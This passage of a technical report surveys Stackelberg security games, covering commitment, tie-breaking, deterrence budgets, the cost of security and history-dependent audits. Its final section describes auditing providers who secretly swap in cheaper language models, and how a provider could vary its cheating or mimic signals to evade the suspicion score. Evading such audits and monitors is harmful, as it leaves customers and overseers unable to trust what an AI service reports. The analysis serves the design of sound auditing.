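- **Left.** The follower expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so Left is a best response if *p* is at least 1/2. The leader then expects *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1, where she earns 1.
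- **Right.** This is a best response if *p* is at most 1/2. The leader expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1/2, where she earns 2.5.

The leader therefore commits to *p* = 1/2.

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, as long as the follower breaks ties in her favor. She can commit to her strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium action is still a best response to it, so he plays either that action or a tied one that she likes at least as much. Von Stengel and Zamir proved a stronger result that also covers *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted third party draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which one to play, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In games with unusual ties, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, and their result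 then compares the ranges.

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, give a short proof that a leader who commits can do at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. They merge the separate linear programs into one, whose variables are the probabilities of each pair of actions. The only conditions on these probabilities are those that make the follower willing to play his part. A correlated equilibrium must also satisfy conditions that make the leader willing to play hers. The merged program can omit those because a commitment binds the leader, and removing conditions can't lower the best payoff. With two players, the merged program gives the same answer as the separate ones, and it was usually much faster on games with 50 actions per player.

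Committing to a pure strategy carries no such guarantee. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, note that it may give the leader a higher or lower payoff than a Nash equilibrium. In the small game, committing to Down raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2. In the example with three deployments, committing to a pure strategy is the same as publishing the schedule, and it raises the loss from 3.87 to 10.

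### When the defender need not know who is watching

A defender often can't tell whether an attacker has studied the monitoring policy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games the defender can use the same policy either way, because the best policy to publish is also a Nash equilibrium policy in the game where the attacker hasn't seen it.

The condition is that every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule. If a monitor can visit deployments 1, 2 and 3, it must also be able to visit only 1 and 3. Monitors that watch one deployment at a time meet the condition automatically.

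The first half of the proof shows that a defender's Nash policies are the same as the minimax policies, which keep the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. If the attacker strikes each deployment with a fixed probability, the benefit of extra coverage at a deployment is the probability of an attack there multiplied by what a monitor would save. In a Nash equilibrium with coverage on several deployments, these products must be equal, or the defender would move the monitor. A monitor saves 10 at A, 12 at B and 3 at C, so the attacker must strike them with probabilities of 0.194, 0.161 and 0.645, which makes the product 1.94 at all three.

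Korzhyk and colleagues then replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. They also change the attack probabilities, to 0.118, 0.294 and 0.588 in the example, so that the products keep the same proportions. The defender ranks all policies in the same order as before, so the same policies are in equilibrium. Nash and minimax policies are identical in a zero-sum game, so the defender's Nash and minimax policies in the original game must be identical too.

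The second half shows that the best published policy is a minimax policy. Suppose it weren't, so that the attacker could expect more than the minimax level. The defender could then improve on it:

1. Start from a minimax policy, under which no deployment pays the attacker more than the minimax level.
2. Look at the deployments that tied for most attractive under the published policy. Remove coverage from them until each pays him very slightly more than the minimax level.
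3. The attacker now strikes one of these same deployments. Each pays him less than it did under the published policy, so each must have more coverage than it had there.

An attack on any of them now does less damage, so the published policy wasn't the best one. Step 2 depends on the condition on schedules because the defender has to be able to remove coverage from one deployment without changing the others.

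The defender also doesn't have to worry about choosing the wrong equilibrium. If a game has several, the defender can take a policy from one and the attacker a strategy from another, and the two still form an equilibrium. The attacker expects the same payoff in all of them. The defender may not, as a small game with two deployments and one monitor shows:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff (monitored / unmonitored) | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
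| Defender's payoff (monitored / unmonitored) | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The defender always monitors deployment 1, and the attacker expects a payoff of 1 from attacking either deployment. If the attacker always chooses deployment 1, the defender gets a payoff of 1. If the attacker chooses it only two-thirds of the time, the defender gets 2/3 and still can't gain by moving the monitor.

This game is unusual because the attacker's expected payoff from a deployment that is certain to have a monitor exactly equals the best he could get elsewhere. Korzhyk and colleagues show that when the two payoffs differ and monitors can go to any single deployment, the defender has only one minimax policy. That policy is then also the only Nash policy and the only best policy to publish.

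A minimax policy depends on the attacker's payoffs and is not the most cautious policy available. Suppose three deployments are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching him at the first, second or third, and nothing otherwise. The minimax policy monitors each with probability 1/3, which guarantees the defender an expected payoff of only 1/3. A defender who distrusted all information about the attacker would instead use probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantee an expected payoff of 6/11 wherever the attacker strikes.

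The theorem also assumes that an attacker who hasn't seen the policy plays his part in a Nash equilibrium. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's payoffs could mix his attacks on A, B and C in any way, so the defender's loss under the same coverages could be anything from 2.82 to 5.88. Korzhyk and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium to test whether the published policy still makes sense if the attacker hasn't seen it. They don't claim that defenders should always play Nash strategies against an attacker who can't see the policy.

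### Restricted schedules and several attacks

Police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and many harbour patrols meet the condition on schedules. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether a marshal could leave one flight of a tour uncovered by flying it as an ordinary passenger. This would require the marshal to promise not to intervene in a hijacking and the attacker to believe the promise.

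They show what can go wrong with four deployments and one monitor, which can tour either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, unmonitored | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker's payoff, monitored | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff, unmonitored | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff, monitored | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose deployment 1 rather than deployment 2. Monitoring deters the attacker more from deployment 1 than from deployment 2, so the defender must not make the first tour too often. Under the best published policy, the defender makes each tour half the time. The attacker then has an expected payoff of 3.5 from attacking deployment 1 or 2 and chooses 1, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 9.5.

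If the attacker can't see the policy, the second tour is pointless because he would never strike deployment 3 or 4. The monitor always makes the first tour, so the attacker prefers deployment 2 and the defender gets −2. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the policy has to choose one of the two policies and risk choosing the wrong one.

The conflict disappears if the monitor can skip deployment 1 on some days. It could then visit deployment 2 every day and deployment 1 on two days out of three. The attacker would expect a payoff of 3 at either deployment and choose deployment 1, and the defender would expect 9.67. This is a minimax policy, so it would also be an equilibrium policy if the attacker couldn't see it.

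The theorem can fail even without tours if the attacker strikes several deployments at once. The danger is greatest when an attack on one deployment is a disaster with or without a monitor. In one of the examples from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one monitor and the attacker makes two attacks:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss, unmonitored | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Defender's loss, monitored | 10 | 0 | 0 |
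| Attacker's payoff, unmonitored | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker's payoff, monitored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best published coverage | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Nash coverage | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The published policy puts most of its coverage on deployment 1 to deter the attacker from striking there. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, he strikes deployments 2 and 3, and the expected loss is 5. Coverage can't deter an attacker who can't see the policy. In that case the defender leaves deployment 1 unmonitored, because a monitor there reduces the loss by only 1, while a monitor elsewhere reduces it by 3. The attacker then always strikes deployment 1 and one of the others, and the loss is 12.5.

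If the attacker doesn't know the published policy and keeps to his Nash strategy, a defender who uses that policy would lose 12.83. In this example the defender therefore risks little by planning for an attacker who is watching. In simulated games, Korzhyk and colleagues found that restricted schedules rarely made the two kinds of policy differ, but an attacker who struck several deployments often did.

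### What depends on ties

With targets A, B and C, the defender uses the same coverages whether or not the attacker sees them, and the attacker expects 1.76 in both cases. The defender gains from publishing the coverages because the attacker then always strikes C, where an attack does the least damage. Without a commitment, the defender would respond by moving the monitor to C, and the attacker would go back to A.

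The attacker has no reason to prefer C, though, because all three deployments give him the same payoff. If he chooses A, the loss is 5.88, worse than the 3.87 at the Nash equilibrium.

The defender can give the attacker a reason to choose C by monitoring it slightly less, as in the earlier example with four deployments. If 0.01 of coverage moves from C to A and B, the attacker expects about 0.10 more at C than at A or B, and the defender's loss at C rises to 2.85. This is still far below the loss in the Nash equilibrium, so the attacker needs only a small preference for C for the defender to secure most of the gain.

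Even with no coverage on C, the attacker expects only 0.57 more there than at A or B, so the defender can't make the preference for C any stronger than that. If the attacker might ignore a larger difference, perhaps because he misjudges the odds, no policy can rule out an attack on both A and B, and the defender has to plan for a loss of at least 5.1.

Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in almost all games with a finite number of actions, small adjustments of this kind let the leader get as close as she likes to her best payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against her. *Pure or Unstable* acknowledges this, but its theorem still implies that a mixed best commitment almost always depends on a tie. The closer the leader moves to such a commitment, the smaller the mistake that could lead the follower to a response much worse for her. When both players' payoffs are random, a pure best commitment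 almost never has this weakness.

The paper also shows that the loss from an unfavourable tie is rarely trivial. Suppose the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from the range between −*W* and *W*. For large *W*, the probability that her best commitment is mixed and that an unfavourable tie would lower her payoff by no more than Δ is at most a constant times Δ/*W*. If payoffs run into the thousands, she is unlikely to have to randomise and yet lose only a few units to a bad tie.

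*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, in games without coincidental ties, if the leader's best commitment is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. If some other action gave the leader a higher payoff against that response, she could mix in a little of it without changing what the follower does, so her original commitment wouldn't have been the best.

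Together, the two results mean that a leader who gains from commitment over every Nash equilibrium almost always does so with a mixed strategy that depends on a tie, so the gain and the weakness have the same source. In a zero-sum game, any two actions that give the follower the same payoff also give the leader the same payoff, so publishing the probabilities gains the defender nothing and ties do no harm.

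*Pure or Unstable* recommends methods that allow for a follower who, among the actions within some margin of his best one, picks the one that hurts the leader most. It adds that such methods don't yet scale to large games. For A, B and C, the margin could reach 0.57 before the loss jumps.

#### When the defender can't break the tie

Small adjustments may be impossible if monitors have to follow fixed tours. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2019) warned that published results which assume the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour can be too optimistic when there are limits on how the defender assigns monitors.

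The difficulty appears in a simple case where one monitor can cover either deployments 1 and 2 together or deployment 3. The attacker gains 4 from an unmonitored attack on any deployment, while the defender loses 1, 9 or 4 if the attack is on deployment 1, 2 or 3 respectively. Neither side gains or loses anything from a monitored attack.

| Policy | The attacker is willing to strike | Defender's expected loss |
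|---|---|---|
| Tour 1 and 2 half the time | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.5, 4.5 or 2 |
| Tour 1 and 2 slightly more than half the time | 3 | just over 2 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to the first policy, the attacker chooses deployment 1, and the loss is 0.5. But deployments 1 and 2 always have the same coverage, so no adjustment can make the attacker prefer 1 to 2. Under the first policy, the defender can therefore be sure only that the loss will be at most 4.5. Under the second policy, the attacker strictly prefers deployment 3, so the defender can be sure of a loss very close to 2.

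Guo and colleagues proposed the *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium* for such games. The defender judges each policy by the payoff it can guarantee, and relies on a favourable response only if a small change of policy would make the attacker strictly prefer that response. An agency that uses fixed tours would benefit from calculating this guarantee alongside the usual solution. The problem in this example disappears if monitors can skip individual stops, because the defender could then visit deployment 1 slightly less often than deployment 2.

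### How much commitment can be worth

*Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) defines three ratios that measure the benefit of commitment. The table gives them for the small game and for A, B and C. For games about losses, the ratio is inverted so a number above 1 still means an improvement.

| | Compares | Small game | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of pure commitment | best pure commitment with none | 2 | 0.39 |
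| Value of mixed commitment | best mixed commitment with none | 2.5 | 1.37 |
| Mixed-to-pure ratio | best mixed commitment with best pure one | 1.25 | 3.54 |

For a class of games, Letchford takes the highest value that each ratio can reach. When several drivers choose routes through a network and the delay on each road rises in proportion to its traffic, no ratio can exceed the number of drivers. In security games there is no limit, even with two deployments and one monitor.

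Letchford proves this with a game in which the attacker gets 1 from an unmonitored attack and 0 from a monitored one. An attack on deployment 1 gives the defender 0 without a monitor and a tiny amount, say 0.01, with one. An attack on deployment 2 gives the defender 0.5 without a monitor and 1 with one. The defender therefore much prefers an attack on deployment 2.

Without commitment, the defender monitors each deployment half the time and expects a payoff of about 0.02. The attacker chooses deployment 1 in 98% of cases, because if he chose deployment 2 more often, the defender would switch to monitoring it. If the defender commits to monitoring only deployment 1, the attacker chooses deployment 2 and the defender gets 0.5. Committing to monitor each deployment half the time gives the defender 0.75, provided the attacker, who is then indifferent between the two, breaks the tie in the defender's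 favor. The value of mixed commitment, which is the ratio of this payoff to the payoff without commitment, is about 38, and it grows without limit as the 0.01 payoff shrinks towards zero.

Letchford explains that this ratio is consistent with the theorem that the best published policy is also a Nash policy, because the theorem concerns the defender's strategy and the ratio concerns the payoff. With or without commitment, the defender monitors each deployment half the time, or very nearly so, and only the attacker's response changes.

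The ratios are a poor guide to how much a real agency would gain because they depend on where the payoff scale has its zero, which is arbitrary in most security problems. Adding 10 to every payoff in the small game doesn't change how anyone should play, but it lowers the value of mixed commitment from 2.5 to 1.14. In Letchford's security game, the ratio is enormous because the payoff without commitment is close to zero, but the gain is never more than 0.75. For A, B and C, the difference of 1.05 between the two losses is easier to interpret, since an agency can compare it with the cost of another monitor.

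### Announced crackdowns

Economists have studied a similar choice for common offences such as speeding. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked whether police should tell drivers where officers are posted. He found that secrecy works better when police are plentiful or fines are high, and announcements work better when police are few.

Suppose there are ten similar roads, each with its own drivers. A driver gains 30 from speeding and pays a fine of 100 if there is a patrol on the road. With four patrols in secret locations, the expected fine is 40, so nobody speeds. Announcing their locations would stop speeding on only four roads. With two patrols in secret locations, the expected fine is 20, so everyone speeds. Announcing their locations would stop speeding on two roads.

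Lazear applied the same reasoning to school exams. If pupils find learning hard, a teacher may achieve more by announcing what the exam will cover, because the pupils would otherwise give up on the whole subject. If pupils learn easily, a less predictable exam encourages them to study everything.

Police with two patrols can do better still by announcing that both will be somewhere on six named roads, without revealing which two roads. A driver on one of these roads then has a one-in-three chance of a fine, and the expected fine of 33 is enough to stop him from speeding. Spreading the patrols over seven roads would lower the expected fine to 29, and everyone would speed again. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) developed the general case in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* and showed that it can be best to monitor some people heavily and others lightly even when the police can see no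 difference between them. The police can choose the roads at random, as long as drivers know which ones they have chosen.

In the security game, a crackdown is a published policy with coverage of 1/3 on six deployments and none on the other four. It works because monitoring has no effect on these drivers until coverage passes 0.3. In practice, drivers differ, and some would slow down for a smaller risk. Concentrating patrols then helps only if, over some range, doubling the chance of a fine more than doubles the number of people deterred.

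The result also depends on drivers staying on their own roads. If they could switch freely, they would all speed on the four roads without patrols. An attacker in a security game can switch freely. With ten identical deployments and two monitors, the best published policy gives each deployment a coverage of 0.2, because if four were left open, he would attack one of those. An agency that considers announcing a crackdown therefore needs to know how easily offenders can go elsewhere.

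## How the cost of security is measured

So far, this report has fixed the number of monitors and measured a policy by the loss that remains. An agency that asks what its security costs may instead want to know, for example, how many monitors would stop attacks altogether, or whether another monitor would be worth the salary. "Cost of security" can refer to any of four quantities. In the table, *m* is the budget, *L*(*m*) is the defender's expected loss under the best policy with that budget, and *k* is the price of one unit of coverage.

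| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual loss | *L*(*m*) | How should the defender use the monitors it has? |
| Deterrence budget | the smallest *m* at which no attack pays better than staying away | Could the defender stop attacks altogether? |
| Total cost | *km* + *L*(*m*) | How much monitoring should the defender buy? |
| Marginal value | *L*(*m*) − *L*(*m* + 1) | Is one more monitor worth its price? |

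Residual loss is convenient for comparing algorithms because calculating it doesn't require a price for monitoring. Authors often report how much a policy reduces it compared with a simpler rule. In a test game in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), the best policy lowers the expected loss by about 80% compared with equal coverage and by about 90% compared with no coverage. With deployments A, B and C and one monitor, the reductions are 58% and 72%. These percentages depend on the payoffs in the game, so an agency can't apply them to its own sites.

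### The deterrence budget

Suppose the attacker can stay away and get a payoff of zero. To deter him, the defender has to hold his expected payoff at every deployment down to zero. Write *g*ᵢ for what he gains from an unmonitored attack on deployment *i*, and *f*ᵢ for what he loses if a monitor catches him there. Setting *x* = 0 in the earlier coverage formula gives

*c*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / (*g*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ)

The *deterrence budget* is the sum of these coverages over all deployments. For A, B and C it is

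10/20 + 6/8 + 2/4 = 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75

An agency could provide an average of 1.75 monitors a day by employing two and having one stay home one day in four. At this level the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away, and under the tie rule he stays away. Slightly more coverage at each deployment would make him strictly prefer to stay away.

The formula depends on the attacker's penalties but not on the defender's losses. If the attacker lost 10 instead of 2 when caught at B, the coverage needed there would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and the deterrence budget would fall to 1.375. The formula leaves out the cost of punishment, so when punishment is costly, it overstates the savings from replacing monitoring with heavier penalties.

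No budget deters an attacker who profits even when a monitor is present, as at deployment P in the earlier example. The result also depends on the attacker being able to choose not to attack. If he had to attack A, B or C, the loss would reach zero only at a budget of 2.6, when B and C have a monitor at all times.

Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, derive the same fraction for people who break rules and risk a fine. They also distinguish enforcement that prevents the violation from enforcement that only punishes it. An officer at a bus stop prevents queue-jumping, so a queue-jumper who meets the officer gains nothing and pays the fine. A parking officer arrives after the driver has parked without a permit, so the driver pays the fine but keeps the benefit. With a gain of 10 and a fine of 40, deterring the queue-jumper takes coverage of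 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2, and deterring the driver takes 10/40 = 0.25.

#### Offenders who stay where they are

In the model of Jalota and colleagues, each location has its own users, who decide only whether to break the rules there. Deterring everyone still takes the sum of the individual coverages, but an authority whose budget is too small for this may deter people at some locations but not at others. Suppose A, B and C each had a separate attacker who couldn't move. With a budget of 1, the defender would do best to deter the attacker at A completely, which takes 0.5, and put the other 0.5 on B. The loss would be 6 at B and 3 at C, or 9 in total, compared with 25 without monitoring.

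Jalota and colleagues prove that there is always a best policy in which each location, with at most one exception, gets either exactly the coverage that deters its users or none. Coverage below this threshold stops only the violations that an officer happens to meet, but coverage at the threshold stops them all, so the benefit jumps there. The authority must choose which locations to deter when their thresholds differ and its budget is fixed, and this problem is NP-hard.

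A simple rule works nearly as well as an exact calculation. The authority ranks locations by the benefit per unit of coverage, covers them in that order until the budget runs out, and then checks whether spending the whole budget on one location would be better. The rule achieves at least half the best possible benefit. With one additional officer, the simple ranking alone does at least as well as the best policy without that officer. An authority can therefore compare the price of an exact calculation with that of one more officer.

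### How the loss falls as the budget grows

With a single attacker who can choose any of the three deployments, the loss falls partly by steady decline and partly by jumps:

| Budget | Coverage of A, B and C | The attacker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | strikes A | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0 | strikes A | 8 |
| just below 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5, 0 | strikes A | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5, 0 | strikes C | 3 |
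| 1 | 0.412, 0.529, 0.059 | strikes C | 2.82 |
| just below 1.75 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | strikes C | 1.5 |
| 1.75 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | stays away | 0 |

ORIGAMI adds these coverages step by step. The loss falls more slowly once the budget passes 0.2, because the defender then has to split new coverage between A and B.

At 0.9, target C joins the attack set, and under the tie rule the attacker strikes it. The defender's loss therefore drops from 6 to 3, although the coverages have hardly changed. The last jump has the same cause. At 1.75, staying away becomes as good for the attacker as attacking, and the defender loses nothing if he stays away.

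Between jumps, a simple formula gives the value of a little more monitoring. Suppose the attacker strikes deployment *t*, and a monitor there would save the defender *s*ₜ. Each additional unit of the budget then lowers the loss by

*s*ₜ × (1/*w*ₜ) / (sum of 1/*w*ⱼ over the attack set), where *w*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ + *f*ⱼ

The fraction is the share of new coverage that goes to the deployment under attack. At a budget of 1, C receives 0.25/0.425, or 58.8%, of any new coverage, so an extra unit is worth 3 × 0.588 = 1.76. The same formula gives 2.86 for budgets between 0.2 and 0.9, and 10 for budgets below 0.2.

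The value of adding a whole monitor also includes any jumps in the loss. The first monitor lowers the loss from 10 to 2.82, so it is worth 7.18. The second removes the remaining 2.82, so a third adds no value.

Because of the jumps, a small shortfall in the budget can also sharply increase the loss. If an agency plans for a budget of exactly 0.9 but delivers 0.89 because of sick leave, the attacker goes back to A and the loss roughly doubles, from 3 to 6.03. Approximate solutions have the same weakness, since coverages close to the optimal ones can leave a loss far above the minimum.

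The defender can first set the minimum coverage for each deployment and then look for the cheapest set of guards, dogs or cameras that provides it. These resources may differ in price and in where they can be placed. An approximate solution may cost more than necessary, but it still provides the required coverage. An efficient method can find a solution whose cost exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

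### Choosing a budget when monitoring has a price

A defender who pays *k* for each unit of coverage wants to minimise *km* + *L*(*m*). Between jumps the loss falls along a straight line, so the cheapest budget must lie at the end of one of these stretches. Only four budgets need comparing:

| Price per unit | Cheapest budget | Residual loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 3.53 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75*k* |
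| 3.53 to 7.14 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 + 0.9*k* |
| 7.14 to 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 + 0.2*k* |
| above 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each boundary is the price *k* at which two neighbouring rows have the same total cost. For example, going from 0.9 to 1.75 takes 0.85 more coverage and saves 3, so this lowers the total cost as long as *k* is below 3/0.85 ≈ 3.53.

Above that price, the defender could stop all attacks but is better off tolerating some. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender minimises investment plus expected loss, and the capability that would remove the attacker's incentive may likewise cost more than the loss it would prevent. The deterrence budget measures what full deterrence would take, but an agency that adopted it as a target regardless of price could easily overspend.

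A common rule in economics is to keep buying until the last unit is worth only what it costs. This works in the model of *Defensive Sufficiency*, where the total cost is a smooth curve with no local minimum other than its lowest point. It can fail when the loss jumps. Suppose monitoring costs 3 per unit and the defender starts from a budget of 1, for a total of 5.82. A little more monitoring is worth only 1.76 per unit, so a defender following the rule cuts back. The defender stops at 0.9, where the total is 5.70 and any further cut would raise it, even though full deterrence would have cost 5.25.

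The jumps also mean that some budgets have no corresponding price. In *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion*, Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues (2026) minimise a weighted sum of infection risks plus α times the cost of defence, and interpret α as the price that corresponds to a limited budget. They vary α to draw a frontier of the lowest risk for each level of spending. In the example with A, B and C, this method would find only four points on the frontier. No price makes a budget of 1 the cheapest, yet an agency with one monitor still needs to know how to use it. So does anyone who must hire whole monitors, since they would hire two at prices below 2.82, one at prices from 2.82 to 7.18, and none above that.

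### Priced security in connected systems

In *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012) do not fix the number of monitors. For each deployment, the defender chooses among several security configurations, such as weaker or stronger firewall settings, each with a price. The defender maximises the expected payoff minus the total price of the configurations in use. Letchford and Vorobeychik argue that resource limits are rarely absolute in practice and usually represent the expense of adding more resources.

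The defender did considerably better with an intermediate option, which stops half of all attacks for one-eighth of the price of full protection, than with a choice between only full protection and none.

Their second change is to let damage spread from a successfully attacked deployment to each of its neighbours with some probability, then to the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Suppose a hub worth 0.2 is connected to four sites worth 1 each, and damage crosses each link half the time. If nothing is protected, the defender loses 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2 on average from an attack on the hub, and 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.85 from an attack on one of the sites. An attack on the hub therefore does the most damage, even though the hub is the least valuable deployment. Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that ignoring such connections can make the result worse by a factor that grows with the number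 of deployments.

To keep the calculation manageable, the model includes only the security of the deployment under attack and assumes that defences elsewhere do nothing to stop damage from spreading once it is inside the system. This is plausible for office networks that guard against outsiders but trust their own machines. In a network with strong internal barriers, the model would overestimate the spread.

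They then raised the price of protection and recorded the defender's spending for randomly generated networks, a network of 18 critical infrastructure sectors, and the 66 banks at the core of the US payment system Fedwire. The expected loss rose steadily with the price. Spending rose at first and finally fell, in most cases to zero, because the defender bought less protection. Spending had two peaks in the Fedwire network and one kind of random network, which both have a few hubs (deployments with very many connections). The defender first stopped protecting the minor deployments, which reduced spending, and then paid more and more to keep protecting the hubs.

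The example with A, B and C behaves similarly. As the price approaches 3.53, the defender spends almost 6.18 on full deterrence. Spending then drops to 3.18, climbs to 6.43 at a price of 7.14, and drops again to 1.43. High spending on security may therefore mean that a defender is well protected, or only that protection has become expensive.

Most failures are accidents, so the model includes a probability that a deployment fails at random. A policy designed only against attackers did poorly when all failures were accidental, especially at intermediate prices. The choice of policy matters less when protection is cheap and the defender covers nearly everything, or when it is expensive and the defender covers almost nothing.

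#### The price of the system's design

*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) includes the design of the system among the costs. Operators could build 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks, as one integrated system or as separate modules from different suppliers. Every boundary between modules is another place where attackers can get in, but also where the operator can watch and block them.

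The defender chooses the boundaries and how much to spend on blocking ("hardening") and on monitoring at each site. The attacker sees this and chooses a route through the network and how much effort to put in. The defender minimises

cost of the design + cost of hardening + cost of monitoring + λ × expected loss

where λ converts losses into the same units as spending. The effort matters because the attacker's costs rise with its square. If new controls cut the return on his best route by 20%, he also puts in 20% less effort, and the expected loss falls by 36%. A new boundary is worthwhile if this saving exceeds its cost, provided that the attacker doesn't find a better route elsewhere.

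Varshney and Wu compared all 256 designs that the eight possible boundaries allow. The results for three of them, with λ set at 0.4, are below. The spending column is the total minus 0.4 times the loss.

| Design | Modules | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated system | 1 | 0.22 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| Best design | 6 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Full separation | 15 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.14 |

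The best design lowers the expected loss by 57% but the total cost by only 12%, because the extra security spending offsets most of the saving. Full separation has a lower expected loss than the integrated system but a higher total cost. The total cost comparison depends heavily on λ. With the same designs and spending, weighting losses at 0.48 instead of 0.4 would make the total cost of full separation slightly lower than that of the integrated system.

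Without hardening or monitoring, the six-module design has an expected loss of 16.46, compared with 12.53 for the integrated system. The extra boundaries help only if the operator pays to secure them. Spending on an interface outside the attacker's best routes is wasted, as is coverage outside the attack set in the basic model.

Varshney and Wu chose their numbers to give realistic patterns rather than estimating them from real incidents. The results show how the costs interact, but an operator would need its own figures to decide how many modules to have. The basic version of the model has no deterrence budget, because the attacker always makes some effort as long as any route is worthwhile. In an extension with a fixed cost of entry, better detection drives out the less capable attackers but gives those who remain more reason to develop an entirely new route.

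### Audits that depend on past behaviour

All the policies so far treat an attacker the same regardless of what happened before. If a defender deals with the same people repeatedly and can identify them, monitoring those with a bad record more closely may reduce total monitoring.

Economists came to this idea by asking why firms complied with US pollution rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violators and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying. *Regulatory Dealing: Revisiting the Harrington Paradox* attributes one explanation to Winston Harrington, who in 1988 described an agency that inspects firms with bad records more often. A firm caught breaking the rules faces more scrutiny in future as well as a fine, so each inspection deters more than the fine alone would. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption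 of New Technologies* calls this effect "enforcement leverage". *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, so high compliance alone doesn't show that agencies use Harrington's scheme. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts.

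An agency can also carry out fewer inspections when firms report their own violations. In the model in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector visits at regular intervals but suspends visits while a firm admits that it is out of compliance, since a visit would reveal nothing new.

#### Audit rates for providers of AI models

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) calculates how much such a scheme could save in a new kind of market, where a customer pays a provider to answer queries with a particular language model. The provider may secretly run a cheaper one. To discourage this, an auditor repeats a share of the queries, and a provider caught cheating loses part of the deposit it put down.

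Under the proposed scheme, each provider has a suspicion score. Warning signs raise the score, such as unusual response times or answers that differ from those of other providers, and it fades if they stop. The probability of an audit is

baseline rate + β × suspicion score

An honest provider's score settles at zero, so in the long run the baseline rate determines what it costs to audit honest providers. Shang and colleagues looked for the lowest baseline that deters providers who value each period at 95% of the one before, mainly because they might leave the market:

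| Weight on suspicion (β) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline audit rate | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.257 | 0.145 | almost 0 |

With β at 0.5, the auditor checks about one query in seven from an honest provider instead of more than one in three. For β up to 0.5, the audit rate for an honest provider is 0.370 minus 0.45 times β. On the assumption that a provider who always cheats has an average score of 0.45, that provider's audit rate is 0.370 in every case, so the whole saving comes from auditing honest providers less.

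The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A provider cheats at a steady rate, so the scheme's guarantee doesn't formally cover one who varies the rate to keep the score low.
- Audits make no mistakes, and honest providers give no warning signs.
- The score rises quickly even when a provider cheats only a little.
- Cheaper models can't imitate the proper one well enough to avoid suspicion.

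Shang and colleagues tested the third assumption on nine pairs of open models, all from one family. The signals were stronger overall than assumed, but rose less steeply at low rates of cheating. The prompts came from templates, and nobody was trying to evade detection. If a substitute could match the proper model on every signal and still save money, the auditor would learn nothing from the score, and the required baseline would return to 0.370.

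The scheme may also fail to deter cheating with the numbers behind this table. Penalties come out of the deposit, so a provider can lose at most 0.30 of one period's pay. Cheating saves 0.25 per period, so two periods of cheating save more than the provider can lose. Shang and colleagues point out that no uniform audit rate could work unless the deposit exceeded 4.75 periods' pay. The same objection seems to apply to their own scheme, unless providers have to refill the deposit or lose future business when caught. In their simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, the more successful cheating strategies still raised a provider's profit by 6 to 9% under the new scheme.

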